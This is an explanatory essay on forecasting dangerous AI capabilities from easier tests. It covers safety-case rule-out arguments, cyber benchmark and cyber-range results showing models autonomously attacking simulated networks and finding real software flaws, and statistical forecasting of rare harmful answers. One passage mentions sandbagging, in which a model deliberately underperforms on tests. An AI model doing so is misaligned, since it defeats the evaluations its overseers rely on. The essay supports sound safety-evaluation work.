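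A convincing test would need a fixed, random sample of the tasks that researchers delegate, including tasks with uncertain outcomes. A company would rerun this sample with each new model. People of known experience would also have to attempt the tasks, to show how long each one takes and which are impossible. To test judgement, experts could score human and AI research proposals without knowing which were which. Such scoring is slow, and experts disagree. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

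## Cybersecurity tests as early warning of dangerous abilities

Safety testers usually reason from failure. They give a model a stand-in task that should be easier than the dangerous one, and if the model fails, they conclude that it can't do the dangerous one either. Most forecasts from easy tasks instead start from success, on the reasoning that a model that does well on one test should do fairly well on a harder one.

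### The rule-out argument

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, set out the argument for cyberattacks. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptable, and theirs has three steps:

1. The developer lists combinations of attacker, type of attack and target, and picks the ones that demand the least skill. If the model can't help with those, it is unlikely to help with harder ones.
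2. The developer chooses stand-in tasks and sets a pass mark based on how people perform. In their example, a technical person without security training must not reach the level of a cybersecurity apprentice with the model's help.
3. The developer tests the model and shows that the tests brought out its best performance.

Anthropic applied a rule of this kind in February 2026, in its system card (a report on a new model's tests) for Claude Opus 4.6. Its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, set no threshold for cybersecurity, but it did set one for models that could replace an entry-level researcher. Anthropic chose a cutoff of 0.6 on a set of research tasks and was confident that "scores below this threshold rule out" that ability. Opus 4.6 scored 0.61, so the test could no longer rule out the ability, though it didn't show that the model had it. Anthropic relied instead on its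 staff's experience with the model, which had failed many real tasks that a junior researcher would have found straightforward.

### How a failed test can mislead

*Safety Cases* (2024) lists the conditions that the argument needs. Three of them have already failed in practice.

First, the stand-in task must be necessary, meaning that any model capable of the dangerous task could also do the easier one. In April 2026, Anthropic reported a test in which models tried to exploit known flaws in an old version of the Firefox browser, with some of its defences removed. When Anthropic took away the two most useful flaws, which should have made the task harder, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better. Anthropic suspects that the model had kept trying those two flaws without success, and explored the others only when they were gone. A tester who saw the model fail with all the flaws available would have been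 wrong to expect a worse result without those two.

Early warning also requires strong elicitation. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified with simple tools. The same model scored 62.2% with the best public set-up, a difference that equals 1.2 units of ability on the Rasch scale. Goemans and colleagues also discuss sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, but they thought 2024 models were very unlikely to be capable of it.

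The margin of safety has to cover all the progress models make before the next test. The UK government's AI Security Institute has models attack simulated networks called cyber ranges. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete one called Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the same model soon completed it in three of ten attempts. A developer who planned to retest only at the next model release would have missed the change.

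The institute's estimates of progress show how hard it is to choose a margin. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February it had revised this to 4.7 months, and two models then exceeded even that trend. A tester who allowed for a year's growth at the first rate would have left room for tasks to become 2.8 times as long, but at the second rate they would become 5.9 times as long.

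A model can also fail a test by chance. One that fails all ten attempts could still have a true success rate of up to 26%, and an attacker can try more than ten times.

### From exercises to real software

Cybersecurity tasks at three levels of difficulty can be used to check the argument. The easiest are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver exploits a weakness in a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. Cybench is a public set of 40 such exercises from four competitions. Cyber ranges are harder because the model has to link many steps across several machines. The hardest task is finding unknown flaws in software that people use.

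The mid-2025 Cybench scores come from the website TakeOverBench, and the later ones come from Anthropic's system cards. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its earlier figures were too low because it had marked some correct answers as wrong. The corrected scores come from hugobowne's summary of Anthropic's chart. The range results come from the AI Security Institute, and the count of real flaws comes from Machine Herald's *Anthropic Launches Claude Opus 4.6 with Million-Token Context* (2026).

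| Date | Cybench | Cyber ranges | Real software |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 38%, Claude Opus 4 | | |
| September 2025 | 55%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | | |
| November 2025 | 79%, corrected to 89%, Claude Opus 4.5 | | |
| February 2026 | 93%, corrected to 100%, Claude Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6 averages 16 of 32 steps on The Last Ones | Opus 4.6 finds over 500 unknown flaws |
| April 2026 | 100%, Claude Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview completes The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts | Mythos Preview finds flaws and often develops working exploits with little human help |
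| May 2026 | | A newer Mythos Preview completes Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts | |
| December 2026 | | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra complete Zero Energy in every finished run | |

How much notice Cybench gave depends on the score that a tester would have treated as an alarm:

| Alarm score | First model in the table to reach it | Notice before the 500 flaws | Notice before a model completed The Last Ones |
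|---|---|---|---|
| A third | Opus 4, May 2025 | 8 months | 10 months |
| Half | Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | 4 months | 6 months |
| Three-quarters | Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 2 months | 4 months |
| 90% | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | None | 2 months |

These are upper limits, since earlier models may have found some real flaws too. They also depend on hindsight, because no one in May 2025 could have told from a score of 38% that models would be finding real flaws in large numbers eight months later. As in mathematics, a tester who waited for the easy test to saturate had almost no time left before that happened.

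Cybench scores also did not predict the next advance. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview both have corrected scores of 100%, but Mythos Preview did much better on harder tests. On CyberGym, which has 1,507 tasks that require models to reproduce known flaws in real software, Opus 4.6 scored 67% and Mythos Preview 83%. Opus 4.6 turned the Firefox flaws into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, whereas Mythos Preview did so reliably.

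Counting completed steps gave better warning than counting completed attacks. The Last Ones simulates an attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. If the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* had reported only completed attacks, Opus 4.6 would have scored zero. In fact, it completed an average of 16 steps, half the total. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, but its three complete runs raise that average. Its seven failed runs must have averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6. This suggests that a few difficult steps in the middle separated the failed runs from the complete ones, much like the hard steps in Checker Jumping.

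The institute then built harder ranges, including Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never completed it. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, the fastest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Less than eight months had passed since a model first completed The Last Ones.

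Success on a cyber range, which is a simulated network, does not prove that a model could break into a well-defended company. In the Zero Energy test, OpenAI's safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a set-up error gave the model a head start. But models have found weaknesses in real systems. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that one had found a five-step weakness in a cloud computing system for under £150.

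A test of the strongest model can also warn of what other models will soon be able to do. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview when it announced the model on 7 April. Willison (2026) noted that by 30 April the AI Security Institute had found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 comparable, and that GPT-5.5 was already generally available. Models that anyone can download, and whose safeguards users can remove, take longer to catch up. The institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put them 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

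### Apollo Research's forecast for early 2026

In February 2025 Pimpale and colleagues, several of them at the safety testing company Apollo Research, published dated forecasts for Cybench and two other benchmarks. Their method had two steps:

1. They fitted a straight line to the best models' Elo ratings over time, and extended it. These ratings come from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. A lead of 100 points means that people prefer a model's answers about 64% of the time.
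2. They fitted an S-curve that converts an Elo rating into a benchmark score, using all the models for which they had results.

In a first test on past results for 38 models, the method's typical error was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for a curve fitted directly to release dates. The method was then used to make one forecast for agents with simple tools and another for agents with the best publicly known set-ups.

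| | SWE-bench Verified | Cybench |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast for January 2026, simple tools | 54% | 55% |
| Forecast for January 2026, best set-up | 87% | 66% |
| Forecast date for 90%, best set-up | March 2026 | December 2026 |
| 95% interval for that date | October 2025 to September 2027 | April 2026 to April 2029 |
| A model above 90% | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Opus 4.6, February 2026 |

The date for SWE-bench Verified was very close, as harshitrathod (2026) gives Mythos Preview's score as 93.9%. The Cybench forecast greatly underestimated progress. Opus 4.5 had already scored 79% in November 2025, or 89% after the correction. Opus 4.6 passed 90% ten months before the forecast date and two months before the interval began.

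Anthropic left out a few of the 40 exercises, which could have made its scores too high. But even if Opus 4.5 had failed every omitted exercise, it would have scored at least 73%, still above the forecast of 66%. On the same assumption, Opus 4.6 would have scored between 86% and 88%, just under 90%.

Weak elicitation may explain why one forecast did better. Many teams had competed for high scores on SWE-bench Verified, so the forecasters had data from well-tuned agents. They noted that far less effort had gone into Cybench, where the two forecasts for January differ by only 11 points. They had also warned that the forecasts might be too cautious because almost all their data came from models that did not reason at length.

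The third benchmark, RE-Bench, consists of machine learning research problems. Pimpale and colleagues forecast a score of 0.73 for January 2026, where 1 is the level of a human expert, and expected models to reach 1 around December 2026. The 95% interval for that date ran from August 2025 to May 2033, so almost any result would be consistent with it. Anthropic's own tests, which use different tasks, are weak evidence that 0.73 was too low. On one of them, Opus 4.6 made a training program run 34 times as fast, while the expert's reference solution made it 4 times as fast.

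### Forecasting rare harmful answers

A model that behaves well in every test may still do something dangerous once millions of people use it. If one answer in 10,000 contains instructions for making a weapon, a test of 1,000 questions has a 90% chance of producing no such answer, but 100,000 questions will almost certainly produce at least one.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict such failures from small samples. They used a model's behaviour on a few hundred questions (the easy measure) to forecast its behaviour on up to 500,000 (the hard target). For each question, they measured the probability p of a harmful answer, which is usually tiny but rarely zero. The danger comes mainly from the questions with the highest p, so they forecast how the highest p grows with the number of questions.

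They used extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. Under fairly general assumptions, the highest values in a large sample follow a regular pattern, whatever the rest of the sample looks like. Jones and colleagues converted each probability to a score, −ln(−ln p). They fitted a straight line to the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare each one was, and extended the line. This implies that for the most dangerous of n questions

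−ln p = c × n^−k

where c and k are constants. It is the formula that Hu and colleagues used for rare correct answers, with the number of questions in place of the number of parameters. For example, if the highest p is 0.001% among 100 questions and 0.01% among 1,000, then −ln p has fallen by a fifth, from 11.5 to 9.2. Two more falls of a fifth give 0.06% for 10,000 questions and 0.28% for 100,000.

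The researchers tested this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They compared it with a simpler method that fits a normal curve to all the scores.

| Forecast | Typical error, extreme-value method | Typical error, normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability on any question | 50-fold | 250-fold |
| Share of questions above a set probability, from 1,000 questions | 6-fold | 11,000-fold |
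| Chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 questions | 20-fold | 300-fold |

The average error was 50-fold, but individual errors varied widely. The forecast of the highest probability was within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. A developer would usually get a helpful estimate but would have no indication of when it was badly wrong.

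The method worked when the number of questions grew by up to a thousandfold. Real services answer billions of queries a day, so a developer would have to extrapolate much further. Jones and colleagues also drew the small and large samples from the same source, whereas real attackers change their questions when the first ones fail. The experiments did not cover that behavior.

### False alarms and missed warnings

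A forecast can raise a false alarm by predicting a dangerous ability that the model doesn't have, or it can miss one that the model does have. An average error doesn't distinguish between these mistakes, but Jones and colleagues separate them. Their method underestimated the highest probability in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the normal curve. They consider underestimates more dangerous because these give developers a false sense of security.

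If a missed warning causes harm M and a false alarm causes harm F, precautions are worthwhile when the chance of danger is above F / (F + M). If a missed warning is 99 times as harmful, a developer should take precautions when the chance is above 1%. By that standard, Apollo's Cybench forecast erred in the worse direction, because a company that used it to plan its defences for December 2026 would have been ten months late.

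For an early test, F can be very small, because the first response to an alarm is to run a harder test. The AI Security Institute paid about $85 for a full run of Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones, so ten runs would cost about $850. If the early test misses a dangerous ability, nobody has a reason to run the harder test. Goemans and colleagues point out that commercial pressure may lead testers to choose tasks on which a model does poorly, which makes missed warnings more likely.

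False alarms become harmful when developers respond by restricting a model, because defenders need capable models to find flaws before attackers do. Anthropic acknowledged that its new safeguards for Opus 4.6 might interfere with legitimate security research. It therefore makes sense to set a low threshold for further testing and a higher one for restrictions.

That approach works only if a harder test is ready. Antipov (2026), in *Двенадцать попыток — двенадцать успехов. GPT-6.2 прошла сложнейший киберполигон AISI*, says the work on Zero Energy took five months. At the 2026 pace of AI progress, testers have to start building the next cyber range while models are still failing the current one.
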